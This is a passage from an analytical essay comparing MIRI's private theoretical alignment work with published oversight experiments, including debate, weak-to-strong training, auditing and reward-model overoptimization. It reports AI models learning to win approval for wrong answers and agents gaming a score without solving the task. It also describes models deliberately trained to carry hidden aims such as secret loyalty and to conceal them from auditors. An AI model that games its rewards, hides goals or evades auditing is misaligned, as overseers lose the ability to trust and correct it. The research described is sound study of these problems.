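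Soares said that the research had gone more slowly than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would get stuck on a problem, stare at it for hours, and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. They might find, for instance, that three apparently unrelated problems all called for order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies relations such as "comes before" or "is part of". Separate frameworks would turn out to be the same one, and the result would be simpler.

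He hoped that enough of this would lead to exciting results on the main obstacles to alignment, and he expected such results "reasonably soon". He was disappointed that so much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions first. He wrote that years could pass between sizeable results in this kind of research.

Finding that one framework covers three problems can be real progress, and a mathematician could confirm it if MIRI named the problems and showed how the framework applied. Without those details, donors had only a description of how the work felt. People feel less confused whether they have found the right way to think about something or settled on a wrong one.

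The pseudonymous donor gave Soares's account little weight, believing that charities differ in how effective they claim to be mostly because some are more optimistic or better at selling themselves. One reader replied that a disappointed report in a fundraising appeal was less worrying than a glowing one would have been. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different parts of the account. Donors had good reason to believe the admission that work was going slowly, since it could only hurt the fundraiser, but less reason to trust the prediction of exciting results, which favoured the appeal.

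In late 2018 MIRI had mentioned two forthcoming papers, and donors could also check whether they appeared. The one on whether a trained system ends up with the goal its developers intended came out in 2019, and MIRI was very pleased with the discussion and research it prompted elsewhere. The other, which was to contain Soares's solution to the original tiling agents problem, was not among the main publications MIRI listed for 2019 or 2020. Papers can be late for many reasons, and Soares had warned that he was spending little time on them. Still, this was the only result from the new projects that he had described precisely enough for outsiders to look for.

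In December 2020 MIRI announced that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach. Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about, the search for new foundations that did not depend on gradient descent, had "largely failed". By this he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue the projects.

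Twelve months earlier, the same person had reported growing clarity every week and predicted exciting results reasonably soon. The two reports are compatible, since becoming less confused about an approach may include finding out that it won't work. But in that case, donors could not have used his weekly sense of progress to judge whether the approach would succeed. His more specific prediction of exciting results was wrong. He had full access to the research and no obvious wish to mislead anyone, so his error is useful evidence of how far to trust even a sincere insider's forecast.

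The verdict also depended on a belief about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. Soares wrote that part of the reason for losing hope was that MIRI was moving too slowly for the time available. He thought the whole field was working to a deadline and that a slow project might as well be dropped. Someone who expected AGI to take another fifty years could have looked at the same research and decided to continue. Outsiders therefore learned that the project was too slow for people with MIRI's expectations about AI, not that its ideas were bad.

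### What outsiders learn from an unpublished failure

Soares offered three possible explanations for the failure and was unsure which was right. MIRI might have carried out the project badly, the subject might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed.

Another research group would want to know why the programme failed. If MIRI had carried out a good plan badly, a better team should try again. If the subject was very hard, the plan might need many more people or another ten years. If the theory was flawed, nobody should repeat the work. MIRI's announcement would have read much the same in each case, so it gave readers little evidence for one explanation over the others. They learned that one attempt by a capable group had not worked, which was reason to lower their hopes for similar attempts a little.

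Soares had seen everything and still could not say why the project failed, so secrecy was not the only obstacle to judging it. Publication might not have settled the question either, but it would have let people with different expertise examine the work. Specialists in programming languages could have assessed the software's design, and mathematicians could have looked for the flaw in the theory. MIRI's announcement did not include a technical account that either group could use.

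Failed research often leaves results that others can use if it was done openly. Kelvin's theory of vortex atoms led his friend Peter Guthrie Tait to classify knots, in the hope that different knotted vortices would correspond to different chemical elements. The theory was abandoned, but Tait had published his tables, so mathematicians with no interest in their original purpose could use them, and knot theory grew into a subject of its own. MIRI thought it might use some theories and insights from the 2017 projects in its own later plans, but nobody else could do the same.

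MIRI could still have had a good reason to keep the details private, since its worry about capabilities insights applied to failed projects too. But the downsides of secrecy become harder to weigh. While the work was going on, outsiders could hope that MIRI would publish it once it was finished and safe to share. After the leaders moved on, someone had to go back to each withheld result, check it for danger and write it up, and busy people seldom do this for work they no longer believe in.

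MIRI deserves credit for admitting the failure. Its donors could not see the research, so it could have described the change as a natural next step or kept reporting steady progress for another year. Instead, it used the words "largely failed" in a public update to them. This gives donors more reason to believe what MIRI says about its own setbacks, including its earlier admission that progress was slow.

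MIRI deserves only limited credit for the admission. It put fewer donations at risk than it might have, since MIRI had already received strong support that year and wasn't holding a formal fundraiser. MIRI told donors that it would make its case to them when its plans were more solid. It would also have struggled to hide the change, because staff were leaving. MIRI said some were going because it was moving away from work that particularly suited them, and within a year most of its engineers had gone. Donors could learn little about the quality of the research from these departures, because specialists tend to leave a cancelled project whether it was good or bad.

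Donors to a secretive group have to rely on its judgement as well as its honesty. Even a donor who completely trusts MIRI to report what its leaders believe still has to ask how often those beliefs turn out to be right. The leaders believed for about three years that their main private project was on a promising path, and then changed their minds. That is normal for ambitious research, but it gave donors no reason to think that MIRI's confidence in its next plan would be more reliable.

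The pseudonymous donor wrote at the end of 2021 that the news had not significantly changed their opinion of MIRI, because they had never given it much credit for the private work. This had protected the donor from disappointment, but it would also have kept them from supporting the work if it had been succeeding.

### Theory in public after 2020

MIRI kept publishing mathematics after the private project failed. In 2021 Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets, a way of inferring from statistics alone which of two things came first. An outsider can do much more with a published idea like this than with an unpublished one, because one of its simplest cases takes only a few lines.

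Suppose a source produces two binary digits, with these probabilities:

- 00: 1%
- 01: 9%
- 10: 81%
- 11: 9%

The two digits are correlated. The usual method for inferring causes from statistics represents them as arrows between variables, but these two variables alone aren't enough to determine whether the arrow runs from the first digit to the second or the other way. Garrabrant's method also uses new variables defined from the old ones, such as whether the two digits match. They match 1% + 9% = 10% of the time, and the first digit is 0 also 1% + 9% = 10% of the time. Both are true only for 00, which has a probability of 1%. Since 10% × 10% = 1%, the first digit is statistically independent of whether the digits match.

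One would see this if some process settled the first digit and, separately, whether the two digits match, then worked out the second digit from them. In Garrabrant's framework, the first digit therefore comes before the second. This conclusion assumes that the independence is not a coincidence. A critic can dispute that assumption, but can see exactly where it enters. Anyone can redo the arithmetic, look for a counterexample or extend the method. They can also ask whether the method has anything to do with safe AI, which the arithmetic doesn't settle.

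By the end of 2021, MIRI had little need to convince ordinary donors. It had about $30 million in cash and pledges, partly because of some large cryptocurrency donations. That was enough for roughly five years of planned spending, and it held no fundraiser that winter. Large reserves let researchers take a long view, but they also remove one of the few ways outsiders can influence a research group, since a group that doesn't need donations can ignore donors' doubts.

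In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans and continued to support both agent foundations and the 2017 projects on a smaller scale. It also spent much more time debating with other researchers about why it was so pessimistic. Outsiders learned more from these debates about how MIRI's leaders reasoned than they had in years, though the debates were mostly about other people's plans and the prospects for AI in general. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation was "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

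### The change of strategy in 2024

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now aimed to help bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems much better and could keep them out of the wrong hands. It continued some research, but thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments first slowed AI development.

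Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its public outreach was going better than it had expected. The release of ChatGPT had made more people willing to discuss the danger, and leading scientists and company heads had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. He also wrote that alignment research, including MIRI's own, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

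MIRI had moved towards its critics' views on one point, without necessarily conceding that they had been right about agent foundations. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers had agreed most strongly that MIRI's research was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. If those forecasts were right, a slow theoretical programme had little chance of affecting how people built AGI.

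But MIRI didn't conclude that the advisers' preferred research would work instead, because it thought most of the field was either studying questions that had little to do with the central difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. A supporter of prosaic alignment could answer that a group whose own main project had failed was in a poor position to judge everyone else's. MIRI could reply that it had judged its own work by the same standard. Neither argument settles the dispute, because both sides were still relying on their own views of which problems were central, and outsiders had no better way to test those views in 2024 than in 2016.

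Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the new priorities. In a note to the announcement, one of them argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run. They wanted it to use its experience in agent foundations to help develop safety standards, and thought regulators and AI companies would respond better to technical arguments backed by evidence than to philosophical ones. Work on standards would have given the theory a more immediate use and given outsiders a way to tell whether it was helping.

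Later in 2024 MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways. The published work remained useful without the institute's support. A student who wants to improve on logical induction can start from its definition and proofs, and someone who doubts infra-Bayesianism can check it for errors. But someone who wants to replace gradient descent with a method that people can understand has only MIRI's short descriptions of what it hoped to build, and would have to discover for themselves how far its researchers got.

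## What controlled experiments on amplification and its successors measure

Soares warned MIRI's donors that years could pass between sizeable results, but researchers who experiment on existing AI models can often test an idea in an afternoon. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose two language models small enough that each training run took less than two hours. A server then compared the trained model's answers with the correct ones and returned a score.

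Such a score requires ground truth, which alignment researchers lack for the tasks that worry them most, because those tasks are too hard for any person to judge. So they experiment on tasks with known answers and withhold the answers from the supervisor, who may be a person without the relevant expertise or a weaker AI model. The supervisor judges or trains a more capable model using the method being tested. The researchers then compare the results with the right answers and with the results obtained without the method.

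### Amplification against an answer key

Christiano and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2018 on five problems, including the permutation problem. In another, the model had to find the length of the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. In a third, it had to work out one variable's value from 64 definitions, many of which referred to other variables. A short program can solve any of these exactly, so the experimenters could check every answer.

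For comparison, another model learned directly from the correct answers. The model trained by amplification never saw those answers and, apart from simple facts such as where a single application of the rule sends an item, could learn only from what the overseer put together from the model's own earlier replies. It learned almost as quickly, though it needed somewhat more training and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer, depending on the problem. Needing so few calls would matter a great deal if the overseer were a person.

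The experiment could easily have failed, because a model trained on its own answers can also learn its own mistakes. Suppose each answer is right only if two easier answers are both right, and the model starts out 95% accurate on the easiest questions. Its accuracy would be 95% × 95%, or about 90%, at the next level, about 81% at the level after that, and below 20% five levels up. In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next, and the models learned all five tasks. This removed one good reason to doubt the proposal, but a hand-written algorithm served as the overseer.

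### Experts, non-experts and a model in between

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested a design that puts people back into the experiment. Researchers call it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the abilities of two groups of people. For example, people with no medical training might use a language model however they liked to answer medical questions, but without consulting a doctor. Doctors would then mark the answers, and if the marks were poor, the researchers would change the method and try again.

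*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early trial on two difficult sets of questions. Participants used the simplest method available: they talked to the model and tried to draw out relevant information. The answers were far from perfect but better than the experimenters had expected.

Sandwiching requires much less of experts than Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI did. Reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* had to decide whether its central definition was the right one, while a doctor in a sandwiching experiment only has to mark medical answers, without judging the theory behind the method.

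Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a weaker model in place of the non-experts. This adds the assumption that people and weaker models respond to a method in much the same way.

### Debate and the choice of comparison

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent looking for flaws. In their only experiment, on images of handwritten digits, the debaters revealed information about an image to a judge that could see little of it. They had not yet tested debate on arguments in ordinary language.

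Between 2022 and 2024 several groups tested debate, often using a reading comprehension task in which the debaters could read a long passage and the judge could not. Judges became more accurate with longer debates and with debates between stronger language models, but not with short debates. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. The debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant quotations, which is useful but different from helping a judge assess an argument that the judge can see but cannot follow.

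These results also depended on what the experimenters compared debate with. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles the way people already use AI, since a user often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. In most early experiments, though, the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in one 2024 experiment agreed with stronger consultants more often, so they became less accurate as the consultants improved.

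If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time. Suppose the same judge would score 70% with no help and 65% after a debate. Debate then scores 15 points higher than consultancy but 5 points lower than no help. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate in 2024 without hiding any information from the judge, debate did not consistently make the judge more accurate than answering alone.

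Elasky and colleagues made the comparison fairer. Their consultant, which they call a proposer, argues for an answer it produced itself. In the debate version, a critic then says whether it agrees, and the judge labels the answer right or wrong. The tasks were programming problems, which tests can check, and visual puzzles, whose answers must match a hidden grid exactly. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5%.

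Debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models, on a measure that gives little credit to a judge that approves everything. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge in those pairings also checked the answer much less often once it had a critic's opinion to rely on. Letting the two sides rebut each other produced no measurable improvement over a single critique.

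This result is useful because it explains when the method should work and suggests a check to run before relying on it. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish the rule. Checking whether the critic beats the judge also requires an answer key, so people could not run the check directly on the tasks where they would need debate most.

Researchers can also use the same questions to compare rival methods. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked together to resolve their disagreement instead of competing to win. In 10 of 12 conditions, the weaker judges were more accurate after this process than after a debate. MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisors had no comparable way to test two approaches on the same problem.

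### Human judges in 2026

An experiment can test whether weak models are good substitutes for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used both as judges. They picked ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the subject. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

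Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, a change that chance would rarely produce. People who instead questioned a single consultant showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable way for people to oversee more capable AI.

The evidence for that is weaker than the headline result suggests. People chose between two statements, so a debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%. The study's five experiments with people had 507 participants, about a hundred each on average, and with so few judges a score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues also report a benefit on related questions that nobody had debated, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but by their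 own statistical test that rise could easily be due to chance.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall might be chance. In most settings model judges gained much less than people did. If that pattern holds, the quick, cheap experiments with model judges are a poor guide to how much debate would help people, and researchers will have to work more slowly to learn about human oversight. Critics can make these objections from the published numbers. Carro and colleagues have also released their code and data, which anyone who wants a larger sample can build on.

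### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took a simpler approach without arguments. They asked what happens when a strong model is trained on a weaker model's answers, some of which are wrong. The strong model might reproduce the mistakes. But it may already be able to do the task because of its earlier training on vast amounts of text, in which case the weaker model's answers only have to indicate which task to do.

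The experiment, which they ran at OpenAI, uses three models:

- a small model trained on correct answers, which becomes the weak teacher
- a large model trained on the teacher's answers
- another copy of the large model trained on correct answers, which shows how well it could do (the ceiling)

Burns and colleagues summarise the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

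Suppose the teacher scores 60, the student trained on its answers scores 75 and the ceiling is 90. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the student recovered half the gap between its teacher and the ceiling. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative PGR.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and their results varied a great deal between tasks.

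| Task | Source of the correct answers | Share of the gap recovered by simple training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Labels supplied with each set | About half for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move in each position | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Human preferences | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% |

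The teacher's mistakes explained part of the shortfall, so Burns and colleagues changed the training to reward the student for keeping its confident answers even when they differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked on every task, and Burns and colleagues presented the results as evidence that progress was possible, not as methods ready for use.

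The poor result on chatbot replies is the most relevant to alignment, because developers use predictions of this kind to train models to behave as people want. This task counts whichever reply a person preferred as correct, so a student could get a perfect score and still inherit every mistake people make about which reply is better. The chess task uses answers that are actually right, but chess is much less relevant to alignment.

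Access to the correct answers can also make a method look better than it would in practice. Student models often improved at first, then got worse as they learned their teacher's errors. Using the correct answers to choose when to stop training gave a PGR on the language questions about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. Burns and colleagues ruled this out as cheating, since nobody will have those answers when supervising a superhuman model. They admitted checking their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but they held back their largest model and about half the language tasks for the final test.

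Later experiments confirm that results depend heavily on the task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes tests on images degraded in 19 ways, and the student did worse than its teacher in 11 of them. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which uses a different training method, reports larger gains when teacher and student were closer in size. Burns and colleagues had seen that pattern in chess but not in the language questions, where larger students recovered more of the gap. This disagreement matters because the eventual aim is for people to supervise systems far more capable than they are.

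### Training with debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind combined debate with weak supervision. Earlier studies had mostly used debate to help a judge reach a verdict. This study used the judge's verdicts to train the stronger model on problems like those in a mathematics competition for able school students.

In the version without debate, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded if a weaker model judged the answer correct. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong and received a larger reward when the judge agreed. A third version, which served as the ceiling, rewarded the model according to the correct answers. The other two versions used those answers only to measure the results.

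Without debate, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. With debate it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak. The ceiling was 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The 45% figure resembles PGR, but it measures the gap from the score reached by training without debate, whereas Burns and colleagues measured it from the weak supervisor's own score. The weak judge here could solve 66.7% of the problems itself. Measured from that score, training recovered about 56% of the gap without debate and 76% with it. Both calculations are legitimate. The 45% isolates what debate added, while the 76% includes everything the stronger model learned under weak supervision. The 45% is therefore not comparable to the 80% that Burns and colleagues reported.

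Either percentage also makes the improvement sound larger than it was, since debate raised peak accuracy by only about two points. Kenton and colleagues rightly put more weight on accuracy not falling after the peak. Without an answer key, developers would not know when a model had reached its peak, so a method that required stopping training at the right moment would be hard to use.

Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment exactly, because the problems and the training algorithm are Google DeepMind's own. Burns and colleagues released code, but their chatbot data and the original GPT-4 models were private too. Laboratories can keep experimental work private for commercial reasons, as MIRI did for safety reasons. But these groups published their designs and scores, so another laboratory can try the same experiment with its own models and see whether it gets a similar result.

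### How fast the feedback can be

Wen and colleagues made their version of the weak-teacher experiment easy to repeat by using two openly available models and publishing their code, data and baselines. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. After five more days and about $18,000 in computing and model costs, the best method had a PGR of 0.97.

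Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that when the researchers tried the best method on other tasks, it scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

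Within a few weeks' work, Wen and colleagues had both a striking success and good evidence of its limits. They suggested that the limits arose because their way of asking the larger model for its preferences gave too weak a signal. Soares spent about three years on MIRI's main private project before concluding that it had largely failed, and even then he couldn't explain why.

That speed depended on the choice of problem. Anthropic says it deliberately picked one with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are not so neat. The agents could submit unlimited attempts, and they sometimes raised their score without solving the problem. The researchers detected and disqualified those entries.

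### Testing the judges with planted flaws

In the experiments so far, the experimenters have known the right answer because they chose questions that had one. Researchers usually don't know whether a model has a hidden fault, but they can train a fault into a model themselves and ask other people to find it. The experiment then tests how well those people investigate.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the scoring system that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, and then trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This matters to outsiders judging a company's AI systems, because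 they rarely see the training data.

One model with one fault can't show which methods of investigation work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 faults, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a particular country, in four models, which they trained in different ways. They trained half of the 56 on example conversations that displayed the behaviour and the other half on documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

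An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses. It named the fault in 35.5% of attempts when it used ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the faulty model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools for inspecting the model's internals helped with the easier cases, but others lowered the investigator's success rate. Tools that had produced good evidence in separate trials did not always help, because the investigator might not use them enough or might misread their results.

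Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and most of its benefit disappeared with the stronger training against confession. Since nobody knows which of these a natural fault would resemble, the 58% is useful for comparing tools but is a poor estimate of the chance of catching a real problem.

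The success rate also doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model, because all 56 models had a fault and wrong guesses carried no penalty. Someone deciding whether to release a system would need to know both rates.

A funder could use planted flaws to test reviewers of theory as well. Open Philanthropy might have inserted a false step into a proof and counted how many reviewers noticed, to learn how reliable their approval of other proofs was. But it could not have tested their judgment of research agendas this way, because nobody knew which agendas were mistaken.

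### Where no one can mark the answers

Outsiders can ask whether the results of these experiments are correct, as they can with a theorem, but answering takes more statistics than logic. Unlike a valid proof, an experiment with a hundred judges or five pairs of models can mislead even if everyone did the work properly. Repeating the experiment helps correct for this, and anyone with enough computing power can do so for several of these studies.

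How far the results advance the research agenda is harder to judge. Amplification depends on people being able to divide hard questions into useful parts. Debate and weak-to-strong training don't require the supervisor to do this, so success with either doesn't test that assumption. Researchers may have moved from amplification to its successors partly as a sensible response to evidence, but they might also have been drawn to whatever was easiest to measure. The scores are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

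It is hard to infer safety from these scores because of the tasks the methods are meant for. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that these are, by definition, tasks on which people struggle to judge performance. The experiments need tasks that experts can mark, but for those tasks developers could train on the experts' answers and would not need the method. Success on them is evidence about tasks no one can mark only if the two kinds of task are alike in the relevant ways.

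Burns and colleagues give two reasons why results from today's models might not apply to future ones. Today's strong models learned from text written by people who could already do the tasks, so a weak teacher may only be drawing out what they learned from that text. Superhuman knowledge would not be in the text, and might be harder to draw out. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people will say, so they could learn to give the answer a human supervisor expects, mistakes included. Current models seem to have trouble imitating smaller models' errors.

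Controlled experiments are better for ruling out proposals than for confirming that they work, because failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a method cannot help a judge on problems that experts have already solved, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones.

Neither the logical induction theorem nor the experiments establish that a future AI system will be safe, but for different reasons. The theorem's proof covers every trader that meets the definition, on every day, with no sampling error, but it is uncertain whether any AI system people build will resemble the reasoner in the proof. The experiments test real models of the kind people use, but it is uncertain whether the results extend beyond the tasks and supervisors in the trial.

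Experimenters can narrow their gap gradually by trying harder tasks or a wider difference in ability. Any of these attempts may fail, as one of the Claude agents' top methods did when the researchers moved it to Anthropic's own training system. A theorist whose algorithm is too slow to run on any practical problem has few such intermediate tests. This makes the experimental gap easier to work on, but its last part, where no expert can mark the answers, depends on argument as much as anything in agent foundations does.

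Much of that argument concerns MIRI's original worry that a capable system will pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Kenton and colleagues began to test this by instructing their model to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and with debate the model reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test and leave models that have learned to misbehave, rather than been told to, for future work.

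## When a measured score stops tracking safety

Kenton and colleagues needed an answer key to discover that their model was learning to win approval for wrong answers. Researchers without one have to rely on the score.

Scores can mislead outsiders at three levels. A model may exploit a flaw in its test. Researchers may adjust a method until it does well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks). And a whole field may take up problems because they are easy to measure. All three are forms of Goodhart's law, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

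### Four ways a proxy can fail

Scott Garrabrant of MIRI identified four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and David Manheim helped him write them up, as he explained in MIRI's *New paper* (2018). The simplest involves only random error. Suppose a method's score M is its true value G plus noise N, where G and N are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Someone who knows only the score should expect a value of

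E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads. If value and noise have equal variance, a method that scores 2 has an expected value of 1. If the noise has three times the variance, the expected value is 0.5. High scorers are partly good and partly lucky, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart, and they argue that no inexact measure can avoid it.

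Regressional Goodhart is also fairly harmless, because a higher score still means a higher expected value. Garrabrant and Demski's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. Discounting changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 1.5 whose noise variance is a third of its value variance has an expected value of about 1.1, which is higher than that of the noisier score of 2. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is ordinary statistical error, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong.

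The problem can be much worse if the errors are not normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the very highest scores. As a simpler example, suppose 1,000 methods have true values between 0 and 10, and a bug in the scoring program adds 1,000 points to ten of them at random. Those ten methods get the highest scores, but their true values are probably about average as a group.

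The other mechanisms can occur without random error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a score outside the range where people have checked it. A wind gauge may predict storm damage well, but its readings are too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the score without changing the thing it stood for. Pupils who learn more tend to get better marks, but altering their marks doesn't teach them anything. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals exploits the measure. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

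### Training a model against its score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used the categories from Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper to interpret an experiment. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. The researchers measured what happens when developers optimise too hard against these predictions.

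Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the experimenters replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its ratings as the true reward. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, the proxies, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. In the simplest method, best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score.

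The proxy score kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the original model and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the losses build up. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance.

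With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 answers (d = 3) gives a higher proxy score but a quarter less true gain than at the peak. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Predicting new results is a much stricter test than fitting a curve to existing data.

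If well-behaved random error had been the only problem, the true reward would have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because of extremal Goodhart, since the proxy had learned from ordinary answers and optimisation produced unusual ones. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. Experimenters elsewhere found a MIRI researcher's distinctions useful, which counts in favour of deconfusion as a research result, though these distinctions needed only elementary statistics and none of MIRI's harder mathematics.

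Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the damage. A common safeguard, penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point, worked no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The experiment involved no people, so it could not measure the gap between what people choose and what they want. It also could not capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

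Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too. They used GPT-4's evaluations of the answers as the true reward, though these evaluations are themselves a proxy.

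Developers can train a better proxy by collecting more comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the benefit grows very slowly. Their mathematical model assumes that the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The best of N such answers exceeds the average by at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. So however developers use the comparisons, the gain grows no faster than roughly the square root of log M. Doubling the limit for 1,000 compared answers would require a trillion.

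They then repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The results clearly ruled out gains proportional to M or to its square root, but were less decisive about the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too small a difference to separate them. For the larger proxies, the predicted curve fit better. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the prediction on human preferences.

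### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of counting cheats

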